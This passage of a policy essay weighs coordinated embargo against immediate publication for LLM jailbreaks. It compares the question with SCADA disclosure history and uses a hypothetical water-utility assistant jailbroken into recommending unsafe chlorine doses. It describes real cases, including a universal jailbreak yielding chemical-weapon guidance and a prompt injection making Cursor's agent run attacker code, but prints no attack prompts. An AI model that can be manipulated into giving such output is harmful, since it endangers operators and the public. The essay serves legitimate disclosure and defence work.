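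Some people decline to take part in bounty programs. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for its model GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, mostly criticized it. One wrote that the subject was very much in their area but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers choose to publish on the social network X instead. However, a forum thread is a poor sample of qualified researchers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many signed up.

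Anthropic's cyber program comes much closer to coordinated disclosure. In the post that launched it, Anthropic invites security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive reports of flaws. The post also includes a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit, and participants are free to tell other affected developers. They attribute this openness to Anthropic's strong incentive to show that it could handle such reports after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak.

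The program covers the most obvious infrastructure risk from a general model. Anthropic says Fable 5's filters should always block its use to manipulate power, water, oil and gas, and transport systems by digital means. For now, the filters are also meant to block security assessments of industrial control systems, even though defenders need them, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who is asking. Someone who got Fable 5 to help plan an attack on a waterworks, which is case (b), would therefore have a clear place to report it.

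In case (a), a jailbreak of the water-utility assistant itself, the assistant recommends an unsafe chlorine dose to an employee who is entitled to ask. The dose could hurt people, but developers haven't set up a route for reporting this category of harm. If the integrator had built the product on Fable 5, the researcher could try the cyber program, but the finding might well fall outside its scope because nobody has broken into a computer. Neither weapons bounty seems to cover it, since the employee hasn't asked for a weapon.

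### Routes that lead nowhere

Piao and colleagues place Google and Meta among the nine companies that most actively encourage reports of AI flaws, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize both companies for excluding jailbreaks. Both accounts can be true because a company can pay well for reports of stolen model data and still exclude jailbreaks. Google has said that it prefers to receive jailbreak reports through its products because fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines.

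Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. The researchers got no acknowledgement of their thumbs-down report and had no way to follow up. Google warns that it may not act on the form. Both tools collect complaints about a particular answer and have no place to explain the method that produced it, so a developer could remove the answer and leave the jailbreak working.

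SpaceXAI at least gives an address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report came with screenshots of several seriously harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

This is one person's account of one report, and it doesn't establish whether anyone at the company read the message or changed the model. For the researcher, though, the result was much the same as having no channel. A control-system researcher could turn to CISA, which can publish without the vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits might contribute to such silence, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence, but they don't offer evidence that this happened here.

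Personal contacts help researchers report a finding, but they don't ensure that the developer will act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to approach people they knew inside a company to reach the right team. FAR.AI has such contacts at many developers, but in Gleave's experience the developers listen, then dispute how serious the problem is, set their own timetable and make no promise to act. A water-security specialist who has always worked on pumps and controllers would probably not have even that much access.

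In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that offers a neutral route for reports about AI systems by sending them into CERT/CC's existing coordination process. It is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

For now, much depends on individual judgment. The jailbreaker known as Pliny built a following by posting working jailbreaks openly, often soon after a model's release, but in July 2026 decided to withhold a technique. No conference rule applied to that decision. Coordinated disclosure requires reporting a technique to developers as well as withholding it from the public, because an unreported jailbreak stays usable by anyone else who discovers it.

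### A grid assistant and a coding tool

Researchers have already published jailbreak findings about infrastructure. *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations*, an April 2026 preprint by Hammadia, Rea and colleagues, reports that about a third of attempts succeeded in the first experiment, which used small models that have since been superseded. The assumed attacker was an authorized user, such as a grid operator, who wanted advice that violated the reliability standards NERC sets for the North American grid.

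The abstract does not mention notifying the models' developers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), any integrator or NERC. Abstracts usually leave such details out, so this is weak evidence that the team told nobody. It is also unclear whom the team should have told. The abstract names three general models and no commercial grid product, so there may have been no integrator or customers to warn. A developer could reasonably reply that it had never promised its model would uphold NERC standards. NERC might have found the result useful as a warning about a type of product, but it could not have fixed the models.

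An AI flaw can be handled differently when it looks like an ordinary software problem, as happened with the AI coding tool Cursor. Someone found that a prompt injection could make Cursor's AI agent run an attacker's code. Piao and colleagues point out that Cursor's disclosure policy did not mention AI flaws, but the company still patched this one and published a security advisory.

The Cursor flaw was easier to handle than the grid finding for two reasons. One company owned the affected product and could change the software around the model, so it didn't have to make the model immune to every hostile instruction. The flaw also let an outsider run code on a user's machine, which any security team would recognize as serious. The grid finding had neither advantage because it concerned the advice a model would give.

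If the researcher in the water-utility example titled the report "jailbreak of your language model", the integrator might immediately reject it as out of scope. The researcher could instead report the same finding as a way to make the product recommend chlorine doses outside the plant's safe limits, which the integrator's engineers already know how to treat as a defect.

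## The case for a coordinated embargo

If the integrator in the water-utility example accepts the report about unsafe chlorine doses, the researcher still has to decide when to publish. Supporters of a coordinated embargo want researchers to tell the people who can act, wait for a limited time, and then publish. The argument has three premises:

1. Some jailbreaks can cause serious harm.
2. Someone can reduce that harm if they learn of the jailbreak before the public does.
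3. A time limit stops whoever receives the report from burying it.

The first two premises count against publishing at once, which would give attackers a working method before anyone had prepared for it, and the third counts against staying silent. Anyone who accepts all three should prefer a limited embargo to immediate publication or silence.

The premise about vendors burying reports applies equally to AI developers, who have at least as much reason to stall as the makers of industrial control equipment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting that a universal jailbreak works hurts them.

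The premise about harm also applies unchanged in case (a), where someone jailbreaks a system the utility uses. Too much chlorine is dangerous whether the cause is a faulty controller or a jailbroken assistant. In case (b), where an attacker gets help from a general model, the premise depends on how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking. These reports make serious harm plausible, but neither involves a utility.

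The remaining premise, that early warning helps, needs more adjustment. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that a software flaw usually has a clear remedy, whereas fixing a machine-learning model may require retraining, a different architecture or a narrower purpose. Users often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, and once the developer changes the model, nobody can reproduce the problem.

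Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but others disagree. Even if developers usually can't, early warning could still help in case (a), because the utility can use compensating controls, such as switching the assistant off. In case (b), the utility has no assistant to switch off, so the argument for an embargo depends much more on what the developer can do.

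### Deciding what counts as a flaw

An embargo can't start until someone accepts there is something to fix. Cattell and colleagues proposed a process for this called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected model behavior outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". This definition is broader than the usual one for a security vulnerability and includes bias as well as jailbreaks.

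The definition works only if the vendor has written down what the system is for. Cattell and colleagues therefore want vendors to publish an extended model card, a document describing the system's purpose, performance, and known limitations. The card should cover the whole product, including any filters around the model. A researcher then submits sample inputs and the outputs the system should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behavior contradicts the card.

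If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential vendor data that the researcher isn't allowed to see. Cattell and colleagues write that in ordinary software disclosure, a researcher in this position can only go public and campaign for recognition.

The panel would also have to distinguish flaws from the ordinary mistakes that models make. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one message is of little use, since everyone expects some errors, but a report of an easy way around the filter is valuable. By that standard, a jailbreak that reliably produces unsafe chlorine doses is a flaw, while a single odd recommendation may not be.

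The water assistant fits this scheme fairly well. Its card could state that every recommended dose stays within the plant's safe limits, and the jailbreak would plainly violate that commitment, even if the integrator's security policy excluded jailbreaks. The developer's card for the underlying model probably wouldn't mention chlorine at all. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause that brings widespread uses of a general model into scope. They leave the threshold open, suggesting a percentage of users or a number of deployments. Water treatment would have trouble meeting a percentage threshold, because there are far fewer utilities than users of a popular chatbot.

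A more serious weakness is that vendors write the cards. Cattell and colleagues let them exclude known problems that they can't or don't intend to fix within a year. An integrator could therefore avoid any duty to fix jailbreaks by listing them as a known limitation. But a utility that read such a card before buying would at least know about the limitation.

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure doesn't set a standard embargo, but Cattell and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found they could make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. The team told OpenAI privately and published only after 90 days. This case shows that a traditional embargo can work for at least some flaws in a hosted model.

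### Getting one report to everyone affected

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but the researcher who finds it may tell only one of them. Shayne Longpre of MIT and Ruth Appel of Stanford describe this problem in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of a 2025 proposal with 34 authors. They call for a standard AI Flaw Report and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass it on.

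The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, it would also include how often the bad output appears, because a utility might respond very differently to a jailbreak that works every time than to one that works once in 50 attempts.

The center would send each report to the affected parties along the supply chain, including data providers and system developers. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies build general models into products without the public knowing, so it is hard to list everyone who should be told. ISaGRAF Runtime, the controller software hidden inside other manufacturers' devices, caused the same difficulty. Longpre and Appel also note that when a flaw transfers between models, reporting it before it is fixed can be riskier.

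Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have since built a tool that does part of the center's job, described in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including one from CISA and two from CERT/CC. The systems had little in common. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organizations, and only three let reporters stay anonymous. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many AI researchers didn't know that coordinators such as CERT/CC existed.

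A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool redirects to the proper authorities. The answers determine which questions come next, and only six fields are compulsory. The tool suggests recipients based on the model the reporter names, and the reporter chooses among developers, flaw databases, security agencies and coordinators. One danger of any central system, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that attackers could raid it for unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by keeping no copy of the report on a server by default.

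FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't negotiate publication dates. CERT/CC can apply its own 45-day policy if the reporter includes it, but if the reporter sends the file only to three developers, each may want a different date. The tool also doesn't trace a flaw through the supply chain, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future work. The researcher in the water-utility example could name the assistant and perhaps the model, but would get little help finding other integrators that had built products on that model. It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or gets them fixed faster.

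### Terms for the wait

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who deal most directly with the embargo, want developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements now rather than wait for a new institution. The agreements could still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work publicly in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments, and other developers whose models had the same weakness, without asking permission.

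Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask individual developers to keep their reporting programs open all year and cover a wide range of harms, including weapons and hacking. They say developers should publish the standard they use to grade severity, let researchers appeal to an independent expert, and share data on jailbreaks with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an information-sharing agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much members use the agreement.

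As a medium-term step, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would check who submitters are, grade their findings, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish with credit, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each model took to fix. Those figures would make it much easier to tell whether embargoes work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many days the embargo should last, but they ask for "reasonable time to fix" and describe the older norm in cybersecurity as a few months.

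The British government has given more cautious support. In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for ordinary vulnerabilities and drew on AISI's experience of judging a contest to attack AI agents. They proposed principles for programs that offer bounties for ways around safeguards and for programs through which people can disclose them.

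According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies welcomed the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic as a potentially useful strategy. But they said a developer should already have sound basic security, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders to look for more, and define the scope clearly. They also said reports should be easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that a program doesn't by itself make a model safer.

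They also left some large questions open, including how public a program should be and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed. The second matters a good deal for infrastructure. A developer that receives a transcript about chlorine doses may be unable to tell whether the model was answering a chemistry student or advising a waterworks, while the integrator would know immediately.

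| Proposal | Findings covered | Who gets the report | Provision for critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell and colleagues | Behavior outside the intent and scope on the model card | The vendor, then an independent panel on appeal | None; they mention infrastructure only as background on EU law |
| Longpre and Appel | Flaws in general-purpose AI, including transferable ones | A coordination center, which passes it along the supply chain | None specific |
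| Longpre and colleagues | All flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Recipients the reporter selects | Lists harm to infrastructure as a type of incident and CISA as a coordinator |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Jailbreaks, especially those related to weapons and hacking | Developers and government bodies, through a clearinghouse | None |

Only FLARE-AI makes specific provision for infrastructure, and that provision is little more than a destination for the report. None of the four proposals has an equivalent of the industrial patch window, in which utilities learn of a flaw before the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want users of AI systems to learn that a jailbreak exists, but only once it is safe to tell them. That may be later than necessary for a utility that could switch off its assistant. Their clearinghouse could add operators to its list with few other changes to the plan.

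### Which findings deserve advance notice

An embargo needs a test for which findings qualify, because embargoing every disappointing chatbot answer would give developers far too many reports and the public very little information. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses such a test. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, separates "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws".

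A finding counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, clearly defined and widely recognized as undesirable. Malicious actors must also be able to exploit it in a way that gives them meaningful help and could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Transluce expects only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses to qualify, the most severe and widely agreed ones, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that concern offensive hacking or biology.

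Transluce generally tells the developer about these findings first. For systems available to the public, it will generally wait no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort. This limit falls between CERT/CC's 45 days and Dragos's 90. If a flaw may transfer to other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them.

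Most other problems, including flattery, manipulation and bad responses to users in distress, count as behavioral flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Sometimes publicity helps people choose a safer product and gives attackers nothing useful.

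The jailbreak of the water assistant probably qualifies as a security vulnerability, though not comfortably:

- **Clearly undesirable:** Yes. The plant's safe limits are written down, and nobody wants the assistant to exceed them.
- **Exploitable for near-term harm:** It depends on the plant. An intruder with a stolen login could use the jailbreak to mislead the staff, but a hard limit in the controller might stop the dose. Transluce seems to have had in mind a model that helps an attacker do something difficult, and here the model deceives an operator instead.
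- **Fixable:** Probably. Even if the developer can't stop the jailbreak, the integrator could add an ordinary software check that rejects any dose outside the limits.

The integrator would then get up to 60 days' notice, though some utilities might well need longer to install the check in the on-site version. Transluce could agree to an extension if the integrator was making an honest effort, or it could publish a warning on time without the prompts. The policy allows Transluce to withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially where nobody can feasibly patch the system. Publishing only the warning seems better for frozen copies, because it would alert utilities to the problem without giving attackers the method.

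If the assistant sometimes recommended too much chlorine in ordinary use, Transluce would probably treat this as a behavioral flaw. Secrecy would then be hard to justify, because an attacker would gain little from the news and any utility using the assistant would want it the same day.

The policy promises notice to developers and allows notice to hosting platforms. It doesn't mention utilities or other infrastructure operators. The integrator might count as a developer of the affected system, but its customers would have to rely on it to warn them.

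Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent AI evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have full editorial control and strong protection from company interference.

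Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has loopholes on conflicts of interest. For example, its employment check misses pending job offers, and it can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back. This criticism is about independence, not disclosure, but the same pressure could affect an embargo that the two sides may extend by agreement. An evaluator hoping for more access might find it hard to refuse a developer's request for another 60 days. A coordinator whose business doesn't include testing models would be under less pressure.

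### Would an embargo chill research?

Critics of embargoes worry that having to delay publication will discourage people from looking for jailbreaks. Academics want credit for being first, and a rival could publish the same method while they wait. Independent jailbreakers often work in public and may see little reason to keep their findings private.

An embargo with a fixed limit seems to burden academics only modestly. If a team had notified the developer when it submitted a paper to the first round of USENIX Security 2027, a 60-day embargo would have ended well before the reviewers replied. The team would have had to hold back its preprint but would not have missed the conference. A coordinator could also record the date of the report to help settle disputes about who was first.

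Open-ended secrecy deters researchers more than a limited embargo would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that critics of OpenAI's biology bounty objected to the silence it imposed and to having no recourse if the company rejected their submission. A limited embargo would remove the terms behind both complaints. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say Anthropic has argued that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

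The proposals could still discourage reporting in other ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submitted a jailbreak and bind them to a confidentiality agreement, though one narrower than today's. Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report anonymously and still correspond with the developer about a fix. An identity check may be reasonable for a dangerous weapons jailbreak, but for the water assistant it could deter a contractor who found the problem at work and feared losing the job, and it seems unlikely to make the water safer.

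### Legal protection during the wait

Researchers who report a jailbreak privately risk a ban or a lawsuit while few people know about the report. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who expose flaws. A ban during an embargo would be especially damaging because the researcher could no longer check whether the fix worked.

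US researchers have some protection from prosecution. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. But the policy doesn't prevent companies from suing or banning researchers, and it isn't obvious that persuading a chatbot to give forbidden advice counts as security research.

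Companies can themselves protect researchers who test their AI systems. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that organizations can make to these researchers. CyberScoop reports that it extends to AI safety and unintended behavior. It protects researchers only if the company whose system they test has adopted it.

Recent state laws don't help much. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states, and four of the bills are now law. None makes researchers liable for anything, and none gives a safe harbor to those who use an AI model in authorized security work. The review covers people who use models to test other systems, not people who jailbreak models. Disclose.io mainly worries that developers with a new duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests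 from legitimate testers. That could affect a researcher who wanted a model's help to examine the water assistant's software.

Most supporters of coordinated disclosure expect developers to offer researchers legal protection in return. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke the developer's published testing rules. Transluce goes further and reserves the right to publish without advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has a record of retaliating against researchers.

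The threat of publication without notice gives developers a reason to offer researchers a safe harbor. But if the water assistant's integrator had never written one, carrying out the threat would embarrass the integrator and also expose its customers, who had no say in its legal terms. The researcher could instead report the jailbreak to CERT/CC, which accepts anonymous reports. CERT/CC could contact the integrator without revealing who found the jailbreak, and it can warn some infrastructure sites during an embargo.

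## The case for publishing without delay

Transluce treats publishing a security vulnerability without notice as an exception, but some researchers do it routinely. Under this practice, known as full disclosure, everyone gets the details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists.

Supporters make two arguments, which rest on opposite assumptions about the vendor. In the pressure argument, they assume the vendor could fix the flaw but won't bother until the public knows about it. In the design argument, they assume no fix is coming, however hard anyone pushes, so an embargo would only keep operators from learning about the flaw. Researchers made both arguments about industrial control systems in 2011 and 2012.

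### Vendors fix what is public

On March 21, 2011, Luigi Auriemma, an independent Italian researcher, posted flaws in four SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) products to Bugtraq, a public mailing list for security specialists. Operators use SCADA software to monitor and control industrial equipment remotely. Tofino Security's *Protecting your ICONICS GENESIS SCADA HMI System from Security Vulnerabilities* puts the number of flaws at 34.

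Jim Harrison, another subscriber, objected that publication only endangered the vendors' customers. Auriemma replied in *Vulnerabilities in some SCADA server softwares* (2011) that the alternative was to work for free and do whatever the vendor wanted until a patch appeared, which could take months or years. Auriemma had found the flaws in a few hours without knowing anything about SCADA, and thought that determined attackers must already have similar ones. SCADA systems are supposed to run on isolated networks, so anyone who can reach one has already broken into the company. Operators who knew about the flaws could check that isolation while they waited for patches.

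Auriemma also had a low opinion of ICS-CERT, which could have arranged payment and credit for researchers but, in Auriemma's view, only announced bugs and then fixes. Auriemma said in CRN's *US-CERT Issues Warnings On SCADA Security Vulnerabilities* that a credit in an advisory sounded like "a joke" as the reward for all that work.

Harrison (2011) disagreed about isolation in the same thread, arguing that publishing an attack nobody has mitigated makes any existing threat worse and that isolation only affects the scale. Harrison added that vendors who rush out a patch under public pressure often get it wrong and have to issue another.

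In this case the vendors moved quickly. Siemens had released a patch by April 1, 11 days after the post, according to ICS-CERT's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Siemens Tecnomatix FactoryLink* (2011). ICS-CERT confirmed in *Siemens Tecnomatix FactoryLink Vulnerabilities (Update A)* that the patch fully fixed the flaws, so Harrison's worry about rushed work did not come true there. Iconics, another of the four vendors, released an update for all the flaws in its product, and ICS-CERT verified the update. Later that year Auriemma published four more flaws in Siemens software, again without telling anyone first, and ICS-CERT (2011) reported that Siemens had patched those too.

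Eleven days is very fast compared with the months a typical ICS-CERT case took. However, the Siemens flaws were ordinary programming errors, which a vendor can fix without redesigning anything, and nobody knows how quickly Siemens would have acted on a private report. Even Auriemma told Computerworld (2012) that public disclosure and ICS-CERT's work had together pushed vendors to address some of their problems.

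In May 2011, Dillon Beresford of NSS Labs, a security testing company, withheld details of flaws he had found in Siemens controllers so that Siemens could patch them first. He did so at the urging of the Department of Homeland Security, and had given Siemens four working attacks to test. Siemens then appeared to suggest that a typical hacker would have trouble using the flaws because the researchers had found them under "special laboratory conditions", but Beresford replied that he had done the work in his apartment.

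In *New Siemens SCADA Vulnerabilities Kept Secret*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared the secrecy to the years before full disclosure became common, when software companies ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. If researchers announced a flaw without giving details, companies called it "theoretical" and released a patch only after somebody had built a working attack. Schneier expected that, without the pressure of disclosure, Siemens would deal with the bad publicity and ignore the flaws.

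Schneier was writing about a week after Beresford's decision, too soon to know what Siemens would do, so his post is better evidence of what vendors say than of what they do. But the complaint persisted, and Chemical Facility Security News (2014) reported that Adam Crain, a well-known researcher, was looking for ways to deal with vendors that apparently made no effort to fix flaws, even after a researcher had coordinated with both the vendor and ICS-CERT.

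### Project Basecamp

Beresford soon joined Project Basecamp, which tested the controllers that run physical equipment and gave vendors no notice. Digital Bond, the consulting firm founded by Dale Peterson, organized the project. That October, Peterson (2011) had told an industry panel that talking about responsible disclosure was "a waste of time", because the person who finds a flaw will do whatever they want with it.

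ICS-CERT (2012) reported that a team of six tested seven controllers from five manufacturers. The researchers could force some to restart, which would interrupt whatever process they ran. Others exposed login details or let the researchers run their own commands. The team presented its results at a conference in Miami Beach on January 19, 2012. The same day, Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced an attack on General Electric's D20 controller for Metasploit, a popular toolkit for running ready-made attacks. Digital Bond also helped produce scanning tools for operators to find vulnerable controllers.

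Reid Wightman, who led the project, hoped for a "Firesheep moment". Firesheep was a browser extension that let anyone hijack other people's accounts on open wireless networks, and it helped push Google, Facebook and others to encrypt their connections.

Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned Peterson from the audience about going public before notifying vendors, according to Threatpost's *More from Basecamp*. The next day, ICS-CERT's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* (2012) warned that the release had increased the potential for attacks and that the new tools could help less skilled attackers. Chemical Facility Security News (2012) agreed that the industry had to face its security problems, but wrote that the project had treated two of the manufacturers, Koyo and Schweitzer, poorly and might have put their customers at risk for no good reason.

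Wightman (2012) conceded that publishing the Basecamp tools was "kind of mean" and expected someone to misuse them soon. Wightman accepted that harm to avoid worse harm later, though nobody had consulted the plants at risk. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had shown that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of a plant as well as a way into its controllers. Amateurs who picked up the tools in 2012 would lack that knowledge, so their attacks would be "quite lame". In five or ten years, serious attackers might have it, and the controllers would be just as insecure unless something forced vendors to change.

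The pressure did not have the effect Wightman hoped for, partly because customers resisted it. Control System Security's *Project Basecamp* (2012) describes a two-hour debate at an industry conference that spring. Vendors said they would love customers to demand more security. Customers wanted obvious holes fixed, such as passwords built permanently into a device, but they did not want controllers that checked who was sending them commands, because they expected these to add cost, delay and extra work. They thought isolating their networks was enough.

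Peterson (2014) admitted "reluctantly" that Basecamp had failed. Thirty months after Digital Bond released attack tools for Schneider Electric's Modicon controllers, Schneider had neither fixed the main weakness nor announced a plan to do so. Peterson saw some improvement in newer equipment from Siemens, General Electric and Schweitzer, but called these companies exceptions. In 2022, the security company Forescout repeated the exercise and found 56 design weaknesses in products from ten manufacturers. SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* quotes Forescout's head of research, Daniel dos Santos, as saying that "not much" had changed. About 70% of the devices Forescout analyzed carried some kind of security label.

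Neither Peterson nor SecurityWeek mentions an attack that used the Basecamp tools. That is only mildly reassuring, because Wightman noted that many of the controllers kept no record of such attacks. Dragos reported in 2021 that attackers were known to have used 10% of public exploits for industrial equipment, though it thought the true figure was higher.

Publicity seems to have led to fixes for the flaws Auriemma found, which Siemens could patch in days, but it largely failed for those Basecamp found, which required new equipment that customers did not want to buy. If that reading is right, publishing a jailbreak will get results mainly where the vendor has a fairly easy fix available and has been neglecting it.

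### Insecure by design

Basecamp's team had another reason not to wait for patches. They called the controllers "insecure by design", meaning the weakness was part of how the product was supposed to work. Peterson (2013) explains in *Insecure By Design* that almost all controllers failed to check who was sending a command. Anyone who could reach one over the network could change its program or stop the process, using the same commands as the plant's engineers.

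Peterson gives the example of the physical key on many controllers. In the "run" position, nobody can change the program from a distance, so an engineer may have to drive to a remote site to fix a problem. In the "remote" position, the engineer can make the change from the office, but so can an attacker who gets onto the network. The controller has no setting that gives access only to the engineer. General Electric's D20 had a similar problem. Its setup software relied on the weakness, so according to Wightman, fixing the controller would have broken the software.

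With such a flaw, there is no patch to wait for before publishing. Peterson told clients to protect their networks in the meantime and plan to replace the controllers within one to three years, the normal time for such a project. A 45-day embargo would make little difference to that schedule, but keeping the flaw secret for years could do damage because operators would keep buying the same equipment. One of Digital Bond's earliest clients replaced its controllers in 2009 and found that every available model was insecure by design.

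Attackers gain little from publication. Control System Security points out that if anyone on the network can already send commands to a controller, breaking into it takes no effort, and another published exploit can't make it easier. The operators at the 2012 debate disagreed. They expected to keep equipment for as long as 20 years, so they saw some value in obscurity and did not want attacks on that equipment packaged into automated tools.

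### A language model as a safety barrier

Advocates of immediate publication argue that a plant should never rely on a language model's safeguards to prevent physical harm. If a misled model can cause a dangerous chlorine dose, the plant has a design fault that fixing one jailbreak won't remove.

CISA and its partners support the engineering half of this claim. They write that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because a model may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information, which would mislead operators even without an attacker. They want operators to build failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

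David C reaches a similar conclusion about prompt injection. Designers should use ordinary software rules to limit what a system can do, and should assume that an attacker who confuses the model can use all of its tools. A system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor place for a language model.

NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* appears to strengthen the comparison with insecure controllers. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev has proved that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. He still wants developers to keep finding and closing jailbreaks before attackers do, until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have.

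The comparison with Basecamp is weak here because an attacker who reached one of those controllers faced no barrier. A model's safeguards are imperfect, but getting past them can take skill and time, and publishing a working jailbreak lets anyone do it without either. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore still do harm, even though a developer can never fix all of them.

Google's position shows that a company can accept much of the design argument without wanting full disclosure. Its AI reward program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (cases where a model's behavior departs from what its makers intend). In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company says it doesn't believe such a program is right for these content-related issues. Its reason is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, which supports handling them differently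 from ordinary bugs but not publishing them. Google says it "cares deeply" about the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and still wants to receive reports.

Still, the exclusion gives researchers an argument for publishing without delay. A company that won't treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability has little basis for asking researchers to withhold the details, as they normally would for a vulnerability.

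### The water assistant under both arguments

Suppose the researcher in the water-utility example posts the jailbreak online today, with a transcript of the unsafe chlorine doses. The integrator could hardly call the flaw theoretical. The integrator could add the software check on doses, so the finding looks more like Auriemma's than Basecamp's. Any utility that saw the post could switch the assistant off that afternoon. Under an embargo that covered only the integrator and the developer, the same utility might keep using the assistant for two months without knowing about the flaw.

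The utilities with the on-site version would be worse off. They would still need to test and install the check, and some might not hear about the jailbreak at all. The network isolation Auriemma describes gives them some protection, because an outsider could not simply type the published prompt into a server with no outside connection, but an employee with a grudge could. If the jailbreak also works on the developer's public chatbot, anyone could try it there the same day, for purposes unrelated to water.

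Much of the benefit in this example comes from the news that the jailbreak exists, because the utilities can switch the assistant off without seeing the prompt. Researchers need to publish the full details to put pressure on a vendor mainly when it denies the problem, as Schneier accused Siemens of doing, or ignores the report, as SpaceXAI seemed to do with Barton-Cooper's. A researcher could publish a warning first and withhold the method unless the integrator disputed the warning.

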